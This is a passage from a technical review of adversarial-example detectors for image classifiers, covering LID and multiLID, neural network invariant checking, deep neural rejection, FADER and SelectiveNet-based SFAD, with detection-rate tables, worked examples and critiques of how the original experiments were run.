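The estimate is unreliable when it uses few neighbours, but with many it no longer describes the image's immediate surroundings. Lorenz and colleagues cite a formula in which the standard deviation of the estimate is roughly the LID divided by √k, where k is the number of neighbours. At k = 20, the standard deviation is about 2.2 for an LID of 10 and 6.7 for an LID of 30. The estimate is therefore least precise for the high values that are supposed to reveal an attack.

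Xingjun Ma and colleagues tried values of k from 10 to nearly 100 and chose 20 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 30 for SVHN. The AUC varied less with k than kernel density's AUC did with its bandwidth, which worked best at 3.79 on MNIST, 0.26 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on SVHN. This makes sense because the bandwidth has to suit the scale of the activations, whereas local intrinsic dimensionality uses ratios of distances, which don't depend on that scale.

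Twenty neighbours out of 100 images are hardly a local neighbourhood. The group use small minibatches because comparing each input with the whole training set in every layer would be slow. The good results with 100 images show that the logistic regression can cope with noisy estimates, perhaps because it combines so many of them. Minibatches of 1,000 images raised the best AUC further.

### Attacks with higher confidence

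The original experiments used CW only at its default confidence of 0, where the wrong label scores barely higher than any other. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, raised the confidence to 40. They used the classifiers that Xingjun Ma's group had released and trained a separate detector for each confidence setting, on examples made at that setting, which favours the detector. The last column gives the detection rate of a single detector trained on all five settings.

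| CW (L2) confidence | MNIST AUC | MNIST detection rate | CIFAR-10 AUC | CIFAR-10 detection rate | CIFAR-10, trained on all settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 59% | 0.99 | 89% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.86 | 54% | 0.94 | 65% | 43% |
| 20 | 0.79 | 37% | 0.83 | 43% | 43% |
| 30 | 0.78 | 31% | 0.83 | 43% | 44% |
| 40 | 0.82 | 49% | 0.83 | 40% | 42% |

The CIFAR-10 result at confidence 0 matches the original result, but the MNIST result is well below the 0.992 that Xingjun Ma's group reported. At confidence 20 and above, the detector misses more than half of the attacks on both datasets.

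Clustering may explain this. A low-confidence example lies between clusters, while a high-confidence one may sit well inside the cluster of the wrong label, with as many close neighbours as a clean image has. BIM-b doesn't fit this explanation, because it also moves images far past the boundary, yet the detector recognises nearly all of them.

Training on all five settings hardly changed the detection of high-confidence examples but halved the detection of low-confidence ones. This is surprising, because more varied training data usually help. Logistic regression has only one weight per layer, and perhaps no single set of weights suits both kinds of example.

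The elastic-net attack, which had also defeated MagNet, was harder to detect even at confidence 0. Lu and colleagues report a detection rate of 43% or 65% on CIFAR-10, depending on how the attack chose among its candidate images.

They also made adversarial examples on one network and used them against another. On MNIST at confidence 40, the elastic-net examples fooled the second network 98% of the time, and its detector flagged 31% of them. The detection rates on CIFAR-10 were lower, between 1% and 23%, but are less worrying than they look because the second network still labelled 69% to 96% of those images correctly. Most of the examples the detector missed had therefore not fooled the network.

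The attackers in all these tests ignored the detector. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had already reported a worse result for high-confidence examples made in the same way. The detector accepted 97% of them as benign, compared with 98% of unaltered test images. Attacks that also tried to keep the LID low produced images that either failed to fool the classifier or that the detector still flagged as adversarial.

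### Does a larger change mean a higher dimension?

Xingjun Ma's group argued from intuition that attacks raise the LID. Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021), in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, set out to prove it. Let d be the distance that the attack moves the image, and let y, which must be larger than d, be the distance from the altered image to some other clean image. F(r) is again the probability that a random image lies within distance r, this time of the altered image. Given enough data and a small positive number η,

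ln(F(y)/F(d)) / ln(y/d + η) ≤ LID ≤ ln(F(y)/F(d)) / ln(y/d − η).

Apart from η, both bounds are the growth formula from the start of this section, applied to the radii d and y. A larger change brings d closer to y, which shrinks the denominators and raises the bounds. But it also brings F(d) closer to F(y), which shrinks the numerators. If F grew as an exact power of the distance, the two effects would cancel. The bounds alone therefore don't prove that the LID rises, and the evidence for this comes largely from the experiments.

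In these experiments, Weerasinghe and colleagues moved 50 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 in the direction a gradient-based attack would move them. Both the bounds and the estimated LID rose with the size of the move. However, the moves were as large as 2.5 times the distance to another image in the dataset. Real attacks on images are usually far smaller, and the bounds become numerically unstable when the move is close to zero. The experiments also used raw pixels rather than hidden layers. The theory might apply better to the later layers, where a small change to the pixels can grow into a large change in the activations.

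The size of the change isn't the only thing that affects detection. On CIFAR-10, the CW examples made by Xingjun Ma's group had a mean L2 change of 0.37 and their FGSM examples had one of 2.74, yet the detector's AUC was 0.989 on CW and 0.824 on FGSM. Part of the gap in AUC may come from the noisy copies, which were noisier for FGSM and so perhaps harder to tell from attacks.

A high LID may also make a clean image easier to attack. Amsaleg and colleagues, whose work Weerasinghe and colleagues summarise, showed that smaller changes are enough to reorder an image's neighbours where the LID is already high. A clean image in such a region may also be more likely to cause a false alarm.

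### Keeping the neighbours separate

Averaging the log-ratios discards information about how the distances are spread. For example, the distances 0.71, 0.71, 0.71 and 1.0 give an LID of 3.9, and so do 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. Lorenz and colleagues therefore skip the average and pass every value of −log(r_i / r_k) to the detector's classifier, a method they call multiLID. With 13 layers and 20 neighbours, each image has 260 features instead of 13. They also choose the layers more carefully and replace the logistic regression with a random forest.

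Their retest of the original LID shows why they wanted something better. They trained and tested a separate detector for each attack:

| Original LID, AUC | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.891 |
| PGD | 0.991 | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| DeepFool | 0.947 | 0.607 | 0.603 |
| CW (L2) | 0.912 | 0.563 | 0.620 |

These figures are for their wide residual networks. On CIFAR-100 and the version of ImageNet they used, LID was little better than guessing against DeepFool and CW, the attacks that look for the smallest change. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and that version of ImageNet has even more, so a minibatch of 100 contains about one image per class at most, and even a clean image has almost no neighbours from its own class.

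MultiLID had an AUC of 1.000 against all six attacks on all three datasets. Most of the gain came from keeping the ratios separate, since logistic regression on the same features already had an AUC of 0.998 or higher.

Such uniformly perfect results call for caution, and the procedure Xingjun Ma's group described suggests one possible cause. In their tests, the neighbours of an attacked image came from the same minibatch of clean images that the attack had altered, so its own original could be among them. A clean image has no such near-duplicate, and neither does an image that arrives at a deployed detector. In the 2018 experiments, the noisy copies had near-duplicates too, which limited the advantage. Lorenz and colleagues trained only on clean and attacked images. If they built their minibatches in the same way, the near-duplicate alone might separate the two groups, and keeping the ratios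 separate would make it easier to detect. They report that three neighbours are enough for high accuracy, which would be odd if the method depended on a good estimate of dimension.

Lorenz and colleagues tested each attack separately with fixed settings, and they say that a detector in real use would also have to withstand attackers who disguise their changes. Their detectors transferred well between similar attacks, such as BIM and PGD or DeepFool and CW, but not between FGSM and CW on ImageNet. *Detecting Images Generated by Deep Diffusion Models using their Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2023) later applied multiLID to recognising AI-generated images.

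## Neural network invariant checking: comparing activations with those of clean images

Like LID, neural network invariant checking (NIC) takes measurements from every layer of the victim classifier, but it trains on clean images only. It learns which activations clean images produce in each layer and how the activations of one layer relate to those of the next. It rejects an image whose activations depart from either pattern.

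The idea comes from software security, where an invariant is a condition that holds whenever a program runs correctly. Shiqing Ma and colleagues give the example of a program that computes Fibonacci numbers. One check ensures that the input value isn't negative, and another checks the path through the program by ensuring that only two known lines of code can call the function. NIC also checks values and paths, but it learns its invariants from examples, so they are only approximate.

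### Two ways to exploit a small network

A typical hidden neuron adds up weighted outputs from the layer before. It returns the sum if positive and zero otherwise, and it counts as active if its output isn't zero. Shiqing Ma's group argue that attacks exploit two "channels": the distribution of activation values within a layer, and provenance, meaning which active neurons in one layer lead to which active neurons in the next.

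The conference slides by Shiqing Ma and colleagues illustrate both with two layers of four neurons:

| Image | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean digit 1 | 20, 30, 0, 0 | 40, 20, 0, 0 |
| Clean digit 0 | 0, 30, 40, 0 | 30, 60, 50, 0 |
| First attack | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10, 11, 9, 10 |
| Second attack | 22, 34, 0, 0 | 28, 54, 46, 0 |

The first attack produces activations unlike those of either digit. Their Euclidean distance from the nearer clean pattern is 26 in layer 1 and 34 in layer 2, so a model of the usual activations in either layer could detect the attack.

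The second attack is harder to detect. Its activations are only 4.5 away from those of the clean 1 in layer 1 and only 7.5 away from those of the clean 0 in layer 2. Each layer looks normal by itself, but clean images don't look like a 1 in one layer and a 0 in the next. Detecting this attack requires a model of both layers together.

The two channels overlap, since the first attack also activates neurons that neither clean digit activates. Another example in the paper better isolates the value channel, because the attacked image activates the same neurons as a clean image of its true class but at different strengths.

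### Training the invariants

Training starts by running clean images through the victim classifier and recording the activations of every layer. NIC then uses each layer's activations to fit a model, called the layer's value invariant, that estimates how likely new activations are to come from a clean image.

To check provenance, NIC models two adjacent layers together, but joining their activations directly would produce far too many numbers. One layer in the tests had 802,816 neurons, so two layers of that size would have about 1.6 million. NIC therefore condenses each layer. It takes the classifier up to that layer, freezes the weights, attaches a new softmax layer with the original labels, and trains only this new layer on the original task. This "derived model" predicts a label from that layer's features, so for a ten-class problem it reduces any layer to ten probabilities.

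NIC then joins the outputs of each pair of adjacent derived models, which gives 20 numbers for ten classes, and fits another model, the provenance invariant, to these joined outputs. Shiqing Ma and colleagues illustrate it with a classifier for birds, bats and dogs. An early layer detects features such as wings and fur, and the next combines them into "two wings" or "four legs". The early derived model may well predict "bat" for a clean image that the next one classifies as "bird", because the two animals share features, but a change from "dog" to "bird" would be suspicious.

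A final model uses the scores from all the value and provenance invariants to classify the image as adversarial or clean. Its decision boundary is the detector's threshold.

Provenance has a much looser meaning here than in the toy network. The pairs of predictions show how the evidence for each label changed from one layer to the next, but not which neurons activated which.

### One-class support vector machines

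The invariants and the final model are all one-class support vector machines. An ordinary SVM separates two groups, whereas a one-class SVM draws a boundary around a single group. With an RBF kernel, its score for a point x is

score(x) = Σ α_i · exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²),

where the x_i are training points, the α_i are learned weights, and γ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The model accepts x if the score reaches a learned value ρ.

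Suppose the clean values of a single neuron are 1, 2 and 3, the weights are 1/3 each, γ = 1 and ρ = 0.4. A new value of 2 scores 0.58 and a value of 1 scores 0.46, so the model accepts both. A value of 4 scores 0.13 and a value of 5 scores 0.006, so it rejects both. If the clean points form several clusters, the accepted region can split into separate parts around them, and the model may reject a point halfway between two clusters.

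The sum resembles kernel density, but a one-class SVM learns the weights and keeps only the training points with a weight above zero, called support vectors. A setting called ν limits the share of training points that can fall outside the boundary. Shiqing Ma's group also changed the invariant models to output the probability that an input belongs to the clean group instead of a yes or no.

NIC needs no adversarial examples for training because only clean points determine the boundary. But training therefore doesn't show where attacks fall, so the boundary may be loose in the direction an attacker uses. NIC's developers accept that one-class models are less accurate than models trained on both clean and adversarial examples, and they rely on combining many one-class models to compensate.

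The detection rate depends heavily on the kernel. On one MNIST classifier, an RBF kernel detected every example from all the attacks tested. A polynomial kernel detected between 79% and 99%, depending on the attack, and a linear kernel between 8% and 93%. A method based on the five nearest neighbours detected at most 26% for any attack. The comparison omits false positive rates, so part of the gap could come from some versions rejecting more images overall, including clean ones.

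### Detection rates by dataset and classifier

Shiqing Ma and colleagues made 100 adversarial examples per attack for each classifier, mostly with the settings Xu's group used for feature squeezing. The attacker knew the classifier but not the detector. For CW and JSMA, the table shows the version that targets the next label.

| Classifier | False positives | FGSM and BIM | CW (L∞) | DeepFool | CW (L2) | CW (L0) | JSMA |
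|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three networks | 2.5% to 3.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's network | 4.2% | 100% | 100% | 91% | 96% | 98% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 3.8% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 97% | 97% | 92% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 14.6% | 100% | 99% | 92% | 96% | 95% | not run |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 9.9% | 100% | 97% | 89% | 93% | 100% | not run |
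| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 13.8% | 100% | 99% | 90% | 96% | 100% | not run |
| ImageNet, MobileNets | 7.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | not run |

A detector that catches all 100 adversarial examples in a test could still have a true miss rate of about 3%. Even so, no earlier unsupervised detector had performed nearly as consistently across norms. DeepFool is the hardest attack to detect on colour images, which the researchers attributed to the small changes it makes.

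The false positive rates on ImageNet are a more serious problem. If one image in a thousand were adversarial, the ResNet50 detector would raise about 146 false alarms for every adversarial image. The researchers attribute these rates to the size and variety of ImageNet's images.

They also tested the two kinds of invariant separately:

| | CIFAR-10, value | CIFAR-10, provenance | CIFAR-10, both | ImageNet, value | ImageNet, provenance | ImageNet, both |
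|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (L∞) | 100% | 52% | 100% | 99% | 30% | 100% |
| DeepFool (L2) | 78% | 69% | 91% | 53% | 81% | 90% |
| CW (L2) | 82% | 89% | 96% | 90% | 84% | 96% |
| CW (L0) | 63% | 98% | 98% | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| False positives | 1.2% | 2.6% | 3.8% | 1.4% | 5.8% | 7.2% |

An L∞ attack shifts nearly every pixel a little, which disturbs the values in the first few layers. The features there are primitive, so pairs of predictions from those layers do little to help detect the attack. An L0 attack changes few pixels, so it changes only a small share of the early activations, but those changes activate different neurons in later layers. This is good evidence that NIC needs both value and provenance invariants.

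Using both kinds of invariant also produces more false positives. In these two comparisons and the seven others in the paper, the combined false positive rate equals the sum of the two separate rates, so hardly any clean image can have violated both kinds.

### Dirt, patches and trojans

NIC's tests also include attacks that don't limit the distance between the altered image and the original. Three of these, the dirt, lighting and rectangle attacks, come from DeepXplore, a tool that searches for inputs that activate rarely used neurons. NIC detected all the images from these three attacks on three MNIST and three ImageNet classifiers. Its false positive rate was at most 3.4% on MNIST and between 13.8% and 15.9% on ImageNet.

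The clean images came from the datasets with no added dirt, patches or lighting changes, so the tests don't show whether NIC responds to the attack or to the dirt. NIC might also flag a harmless photograph taken through a dirty lens, and its training, unlike LID's, includes no noisy images that would teach it not to.

In a trojan attack, the attacker alters the classifier itself. They design a small patch, called a trigger, and retrain some of the neurons so that any image with the trigger gets the label they chose. The classifier still works on ordinary images. Two trojaned MNIST classifiers labelled 93% and about 95% of normal digits correctly, but the trigger worked every time.

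NIC detected every triggered image on these classifiers and on a trojaned face recogniser with 2,622 labels, with false positive rates of 2.4% to 3.7%. For one triggered photograph of the actor Mark Pellegrino, the derived model at layer 17 assigned a probability of 87% to Pellegrino, but the derived model at layer 18 assigned 93% to A.J. Buckley, the attacker's target. This disagreement indicates an attack because the two layers normally agree on clean photographs. The provenance invariants alone detected every triggered image, whereas the value invariants detected 46% on the face recogniser and 72% and 76% on MNIST.

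A violation doesn't reveal its cause, however. NIC can't tell a trojaned classifier from one that is merely vulnerable to patches.

### Comparison with feature squeezing, MagNet and LID

The group ran the earlier detectors on the same attacks, with Carlini and Wagner's network on CIFAR-10 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, NIC | CIFAR-10, MagNet | CIFAR-10, LID | CIFAR-10, squeezing | ImageNet, NIC | ImageNet, LID | ImageNet, squeezing |
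|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 100% | 94% | 21% | 100% | 82% | 43% |
| BIM | 100% | 100% | 96% | 55% | 100% | 78% | 64% |
| DeepFool | 91% | 87% | 84% | 77% | 90% | 83% | 79% |
| CW (L2) | 96% | 89% | 86% | 100% | 96% | 78% | 92% |
| CW (L0) | 98% | 76% | 90% | 98% | 100% | 79% | 98% |
| JSMA | 94% | 72% | 92% | 84% | not run | not run | not run |
| False positives | 3.8% | 6.4% | 5.6% | 4.9% | 7.2% | 14.5% | 8.3% |

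NIC's advantage is that it performs consistently across attacks. Feature squeezing beats it on CW (L2) for CIFAR-10, and MagNet equals it on FGSM and BIM, but each often misses some other attacks. On ImageNet, the group replaced MagNet with a denoiser designed for large images, which detected 97% of FGSM images but only 81% of CW (L0) images.

The gap is larger on the other attacks. Feature squeezing detected between 67% and 82% of the trojan images. In many cases, squeezing weakened the trigger without disabling it, so the label stayed the same. Feature squeezing detected only about 40% of the images with changed lighting, because it can't undo a uniform shift in brightness. LID detected at least 97% of the trojan images on MNIST but 75% on faces.

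NIC has lower false positive rates in this comparison than in the paper's main results for the same classifiers. The rate is 7.2% instead of 13.8% on Inception-v3, and 2.5% instead of 15.2% on VGG19 under the DeepXplore attacks. At the higher rates, NIC would produce more false alarms on ImageNet than feature squeezing and about as many as LID.

### A model for every layer

A classifier with R hidden layers needs R value invariants and R − 1 provenance invariants, each of which is a one-class model. Including the final one-class model, the total is 2R, so ten hidden layers require 20 one-class models and fifty require 100. Each layer also needs its own softmax model.

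The number of models grows only in proportion to depth, but each model can be very large. The setting ν also determines the minimum share of training points that become support vectors. With ν = 0.01 and 50,000 training images, a model has to store the activations of at least 500 images. For the layer with 802,816 neurons, that is about 400 million numbers, while all of ResNet50 has roughly 26 million weights. A softmax layer connecting those neurons to ImageNet's 1,000 labels would add another 800 million weights. The activations of large networks therefore have to be shrunk first.

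Aldahdooh and colleagues used principal component analysis, which describes data by the directions in which they vary most. For any layer with more than 5,000 features, they kept only the first 5,000 components, which would cut the 400 million numbers to 2.5 million. This saves memory but discards the directions in which clean images vary least, where an attack might be easiest to notice.

Shiqing Ma's group found that NIC added 3% to 4% to classification time on MNIST, 8% to 9% on CIFAR-10 and 18% to 28% on ImageNet. They note that much of the checking can run in parallel with the classifier, but the final decision still has to wait for the last layer's models. Aldahdooh's group rank NIC as the most demanding of the eight detectors they tested in training, storage and delay.

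### Where an attack has to leave the clean range

NIC assumes that clean images of a class share stable activation patterns, and that an adversarial example breaks them in at least one layer. There is a reasonable argument for the second assumption. A small change to the pixels can't change the first layer's activations much, so they still resemble those of the original class. By the last layer, the activations must favour the wrong class, so they have to shift from one class's pattern to the other's somewhere in between. If they pass through values that no clean image produces, a value invariant can detect the shift, and if they switch directly from one pattern to the other, a provenance invariant can.

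But the probability of the wrong label could also rise gradually through a deep network, so that every pair of adjacent layers looks normal. Provenance invariants don't compare distant layers, such as 3 and 30, though the final model might still detect the attack from many slightly low scores.

The first part of the assumption is weakest in the early layers and on varied data. A derived model near the input can use only edges and colours, so it mislabels many clean images that later layers label correctly. The predicted labels of clean images therefore also change between layers, and an invariant that doesn't allow for this raises false alarms. This may be why provenance invariants account for most of the false positives on ImageNet in the comparison, at 5.8% against 1.4% for value invariants.

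NIC also fits each value invariant to all classes together, so activations typical of clean cat images count as normal even in an image that the classifier labels "dog". I-defender, an earlier detector that Aldahdooh and colleagues describe, fits a separate distribution for each class, but only in the fully connected layers.

### Retests and successors

Aldahdooh and colleagues retested NIC and confirmed the near-perfect detection on MNIST but not the results on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, NIC caught 44% of FGSM images at an L∞ limit of 8/255, with a false positive rate of 10%. In the original experiment, it caught 100% with a false positive rate of about 4%. The two groups used different classifiers and attack settings, and Aldahdooh and colleagues didn't tune the one-class SVMs because of the computation required. They also swap the names of the two invariants, using "provenance" for the activations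 of a single layer.

On Tiny-ImageNet, their version of NIC detected every image from all 21 attacks, again with about 10% false positives. This is surprising because the other detectors did badly on this dataset. One possible explanation is that they set γ = 1 for the single-layer models. If two images differ by 0.1 on each of 5,000 features, their squared distance is 50 and the kernel value is about 10⁻²². The kernel value would then be close to zero for any two different images, and the model would accept as clean only the images it was fitted to. Testing it on new clean images would show whether it had learned anything about attacks.

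Later detectors are mostly designed to use fewer measurements. *Can the state of relevant neurons in a deep neural networks serve as indicators for detecting adversarial attacks?* (2020) looks for the neurons that cause a misclassification, and *AdvCheck* (2023) checks for abnormal behaviour in a single layer. Both avoid modelling every layer, but they depend on choosing the right neurons or layer. The results for NIC's separate invariants suggest that this choice is difficult, because different attacks are detectable in different parts of the network.

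Aldahdooh's group describe RAID, which trains on adversarial images as well as clean ones and learns from the differences in their activations. An extended version trains a pool of detectors on random sets of neurons and picks one at random for each input. Work on graphs of a network's activity has also continued the idea of provenance. *DeepProv* (2025) uses such graphs to characterise and repair networks, and cites CIGA, a 2024 detector based on "critical inference graphs".

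## Deep neural rejection and SFAD: rejecting images that classifiers on the last layers do not recognise

Deep neural rejection and SFAD use only a few layers near the end of the victim classifier, whereas NIC takes measurements from every layer. Both methods train new classifiers on the activations of those few layers, using clean images and their class labels. The new classifiers are support vector machines in deep neural rejection and small neural networks in SFAD. Both methods reject an image when the new classifiers have low confidence in every label. SFAD also rejects images that it labels differently from the victim classifier.

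### A support vector machine for each layer

Sotgiu and colleagues used the victim classifier's last three layers on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, they used the last layer and two somewhat earlier ones to keep the number of features manageable. For each layer, they trained an SVM with an RBF kernel to predict an image's label from that layer's activations. Unlike NIC's one-class SVMs, which only separate clean images from everything else, these SVMs also separate the classes from one another.

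Write z for an image's activations in one layer. The SVM's score for class k is

s_k(z) = Σ y_i α_i exp(−γ‖z − z_i‖²) + b_k.

As in NIC's one-class SVMs, the z_i are the support vectors and the α_i are their weights. This formula adds y_i, which is 1 for images of class k and −1 for all others, and a learned constant b_k. An image therefore scores high for "cat" only if its activations are close to those of cats and not equally close to those of other animals.

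*FADER* (Crecchi, Melis and colleagues, 2020) used γ = 0.01 for one MNIST layer. Two images then have a similarity of 0.37 when their activations are 10 apart, 0.02 when they are 20 apart and 0.0001 when they are 30 apart.

### Why softmax confidence is a poor guide to distance

A simple case with one activation and two classes shows why Sotgiu's group used this kernel. Suppose the activation z is about −1 for clean dogs and about 1 for clean cats. An ordinary last layer computes the logits 2z for "cat" and −2z for "dog". An RBF SVM has one support vector at −1 and one at 1, with both weights and γ equal to 1 and no constant. Compare two points:

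| | z = 1.2 | z = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest training image | 0.2 | 5 |
| Softmax probability of "cat" | 0.992 | 0.99999999996 |
| RBF score for "cat" | 0.953 | 0.00000000001 |

Softmax confidence depends on the difference between the two logits, which keeps growing as z moves away from the boundary between the classes. The point at 6 is unlike any cat in the training data, yet its softmax confidence is higher than that of the point at 1.2. No minimum softmax confidence can therefore reject the far point and accept the near one, but an RBF threshold of 0.5 does.

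The formula includes a constant b_k, so the score of an image far from all the training data falls to b_k instead of zero. The threshold must therefore be higher than the largest b_k, or the detector will accept images unlike any it was trained on.

### Combining the layers

With ten classes and three layers, the SVMs produce 30 scores per image. Another RBF SVM, the combiner, computes a final score for each class from these 30 scores. The detector rejects the image if the highest final score does not exceed a threshold θ. Otherwise it returns the class with that score.

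The combiner can detect an attack that looks normal in the last layer. Suppose there are only two classes, and the combiner has one support vector for each. The typical cat scores (0.9, 0.1) for "cat" and "dog" in every layer, and the typical dog scores (0.1, 0.9). With γ = 1, equal weights and no constant, two new images get these results:

| Image | First layer | Second layer | Last layer | Highest final score |
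|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.89 |
| Dog altered to pass as a cat | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.08 |

In the last layer, the altered dog matches the typical cat exactly. But across all three layers, it is far from both typical patterns, so its final score is low. NIC's provenance invariants test for a similar conflict, but they compare only adjacent layers, while the combiner uses all the chosen layers at once.

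To train the combiner, Sotgiu's group divided the training images into three parts. They trained the layer SVMs on two parts, computed scores for the third, and repeated this until every image had scores from SVMs that had not seen it. Otherwise, the combiner would learn from unrealistically good scores. For the same reason, they did not train the SVMs on images used to train the victim classifier. The tutorial *Deep Neural Rejection* for SecML, an open-source Python library, shows how to build the detector.

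Crecchi and colleagues point out that detectors of this kind do not use the victim classifier's prediction. In deep neural rejection, the combiner labels the accepted images, so the method replaces the victim classifier's final decision and can change a clean image's label without rejecting the image.

### Clean images and the value of earlier layers

Sotgiu's group set θ to reject 10% of clean images and counted each rejection as an error. Accuracy on clean images therefore could not exceed 90%, and the unprotected classifiers did slightly better. Crecchi and colleagues used the same rejection rate but report clean accuracies of 96.1% on MNIST and 91.3% on CIFAR-10, so they cannot have counted every rejection as an error.

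Neural rejection, an earlier detector by Melis and colleagues, uses a single RBF SVM on the last layer. Its clean accuracy in the same experiments was 98.4% on MNIST and 91.5% on CIFAR-10, so adding earlier layers did not help with clean images. Deep neural rejection adds them because even a small perturbation can make an image indistinguishable from the wrong class in the last layer.

Sotgiu's group compared the two detectors using an attack that takes the detector into account. Deep neural rejection was slightly more accurate, though *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) later found faults in how the group ran the attack. On CIFAR-10, for L2 changes between 0.1 and 1, the last-layer detector unexpectedly rejected more images, but deep neural rejection was still more accurate because it correctly labelled more of the images it accepted. In this range, the earlier layers improved classification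 rather than detection.

### Where the activations have to land

Deep neural rejection assumes that an adversarial example's activations lie far from those of clean images of the predicted class, in at least one of the chosen layers. Whether this holds depends on how far the attack moves the activations. In the example with one activation, the attack starts with a dog image at −1 and moves it towards the cats. The detector rejects the image at 0, where both RBF scores are zero, accepts it at 1, where it is among the cats, and rejects it again at 6, where it is past them.

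In experiments, too, rejection rates rise for small changes to the image and fall for larger ones, once the images reach the region of another class. When Crecchi's group ran tests on MNIST with attackers unaware of the detector, the rate rose again at the largest changes.

The accuracy curves from these experiments exaggerate the first rise. Sotgiu's group count a rejection as correct only if the image was altered, so accuracy can jump by up to ten percentage points between no attack and a negligible one. The rejection rate is a better guide because it doesn't depend on this rule.

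### FADER: limiting the number of comparisons

An RBF SVM compares each new image with every support vector, and the designer can't choose how many there are. The support vectors are always training images, and they all use the same γ. FADER replaces each SVM with an RBF network, which adds up similarities in the same way but has a fixed number of reference points, called prototypes. Training adjusts each prototype's position and width, so an RBF network needs far fewer prototypes than an SVM needs support vectors. In a two-dimensional toy problem with three classes, an SVM used 34 support vectors, while an RBF network needed three prototypes.

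Crecchi and colleagues rebuilt deep neural rejection with RBF networks. The totals below come from adding up the published counts for each component:

| Version | First layer | Second layer | Third layer | Combiner | Total | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SVMs | 2,304 | 2,375 | 736 | 9,152 | 14,567 | 96.1% |
| MNIST, RBF networks | 250 | 250 | 50 | 10 | 560 | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10, SVMs | 7,198 | 3,100 | 5,257 | 10,000 | 25,555 | 91.3% |
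| CIFAR-10, RBF networks | 500 | 300 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 89.2% |

By these totals, FADER cuts the number of prototypes by a factor of about 26 on both datasets. The paper gives factors of 20 and 28, but two of its printed totals don't match their components. For the last-layer detector, the paper reports reductions by factors of about 73 on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10.

Crecchi and colleagues counted prototypes instead of measuring running time, which may not fall by the same factor. A combiner prototype has only 30 numbers, while one in an earlier layer can have thousands, so comparisons in the earlier layers take much longer.

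The counts also show that the original combiners discarded few of their training images. Each experiment used 10,000, and the CIFAR-10 combiner kept all of them as support vectors, so the large savings in the combiner are less surprising. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about two points, although the paper reports no loss of performance and the attack curves are similar.

### SelectiveNet: learning when to abstain

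Sotgiu's group suggested testing networks that learn to abstain, which earlier researchers had not tried against adversarial examples. SFAD builds on one such network, *SelectiveNet*. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) trained it to classify images and, at the same time, to learn which ones to leave unclassified. They compare it to a student who has to answer only five of ten exam questions and can therefore concentrate on the five easiest topics.

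SelectiveNet has a shared body and three output branches, called heads. The prediction head returns class probabilities. The selection head returns a number g(x) between 0 and 1, and the network abstains if this number is too low. The designer sets a target coverage c, the share of images the network should answer. Training then minimises

selective risk + λ · max(0, c − coverage)².

Coverage is the average of g(x), and selective risk is the average of loss × g(x), divided by coverage. The selection head can lower the risk by giving difficult images a small g(x), but the second term adds a penalty if coverage falls below the target. Geifman and El-Yaniv set λ to 32.

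Suppose the losses on four images are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0, and the target coverage is 0.9. The selection head gives the first three images the value 1, so only its value for the difficult fourth image varies:

| g for the fourth image | Coverage | Selective risk | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
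| 0 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.85 |

Ignoring the fourth image completely gives the lowest risk but the highest sum. The best of the four options gives that image a reduced weight and just meets the coverage target.

The third head also predicts the label, but its loss counts every image equally. Without this loss, the network could start ignoring images before it had learned useful features, and then overfit to the rest. Geifman and El-Yaniv gave this loss the same weight as the selective loss and used the third head only during training.

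On clean CIFAR-10 images, SelectiveNet's error rate was 6.8% when it classified every image, 2.4% at 90% coverage and 0.3% at 70% coverage. An ordinary network that abstained when its softmax confidence was low had error rates of 2.9% and 0.4% at the same two coverages, so SelectiveNet was only slightly better. More importantly for SFAD, SelectiveNet learns from clean images that are hard to classify, and adversarial examples may not resemble them.

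### Processing the layer outputs

In the revised SFAD paper, *Revisiting Model's Uncertainty and Confidences for Adversarial Example Detection*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021) attach a SelectiveNet classifier to each of the last three layers. In their review, Aldahdooh and colleagues used the same layers for SFAD as for deep neural rejection.

They object that deep neural rejection uses the layer outputs unchanged, so its SVMs merely approximate the victim classifier and may share its mistakes. SFAD therefore processes the outputs first, in four kinds of block:

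- The autoencoder block reduces the number of channels to a half, a quarter and then a sixteenth, and expands them again. A layer with 64 channels shrinks to 4 at the narrowest point. The block then adds the original input to the result.
- The up- and down-sampling block doubles the height and width twice by interpolation, then restores the original size by averaging. It also adds the original input to the result.
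- The noise block adds a little Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.05, before and after the autoencoder. It then joins the noisy and noise-free features.
- The bottleneck block applies three convolutions, with 1,024, 512 and 256 filters. The first and last combine channels at a single position, and the middle one also uses the neighbouring positions.

The blocks learn from clean images, so Aldahdooh's group expect them to preserve clean features better than adversarial ones. MagNet relies on a similar assumption about pixels, but it uses the reconstruction error as a score. SFAD does not use the error. It gives the processed features to the classifier, which should be less confident if those features are unusual. Two of the blocks add the original features back, so they can't filter out an attack completely.

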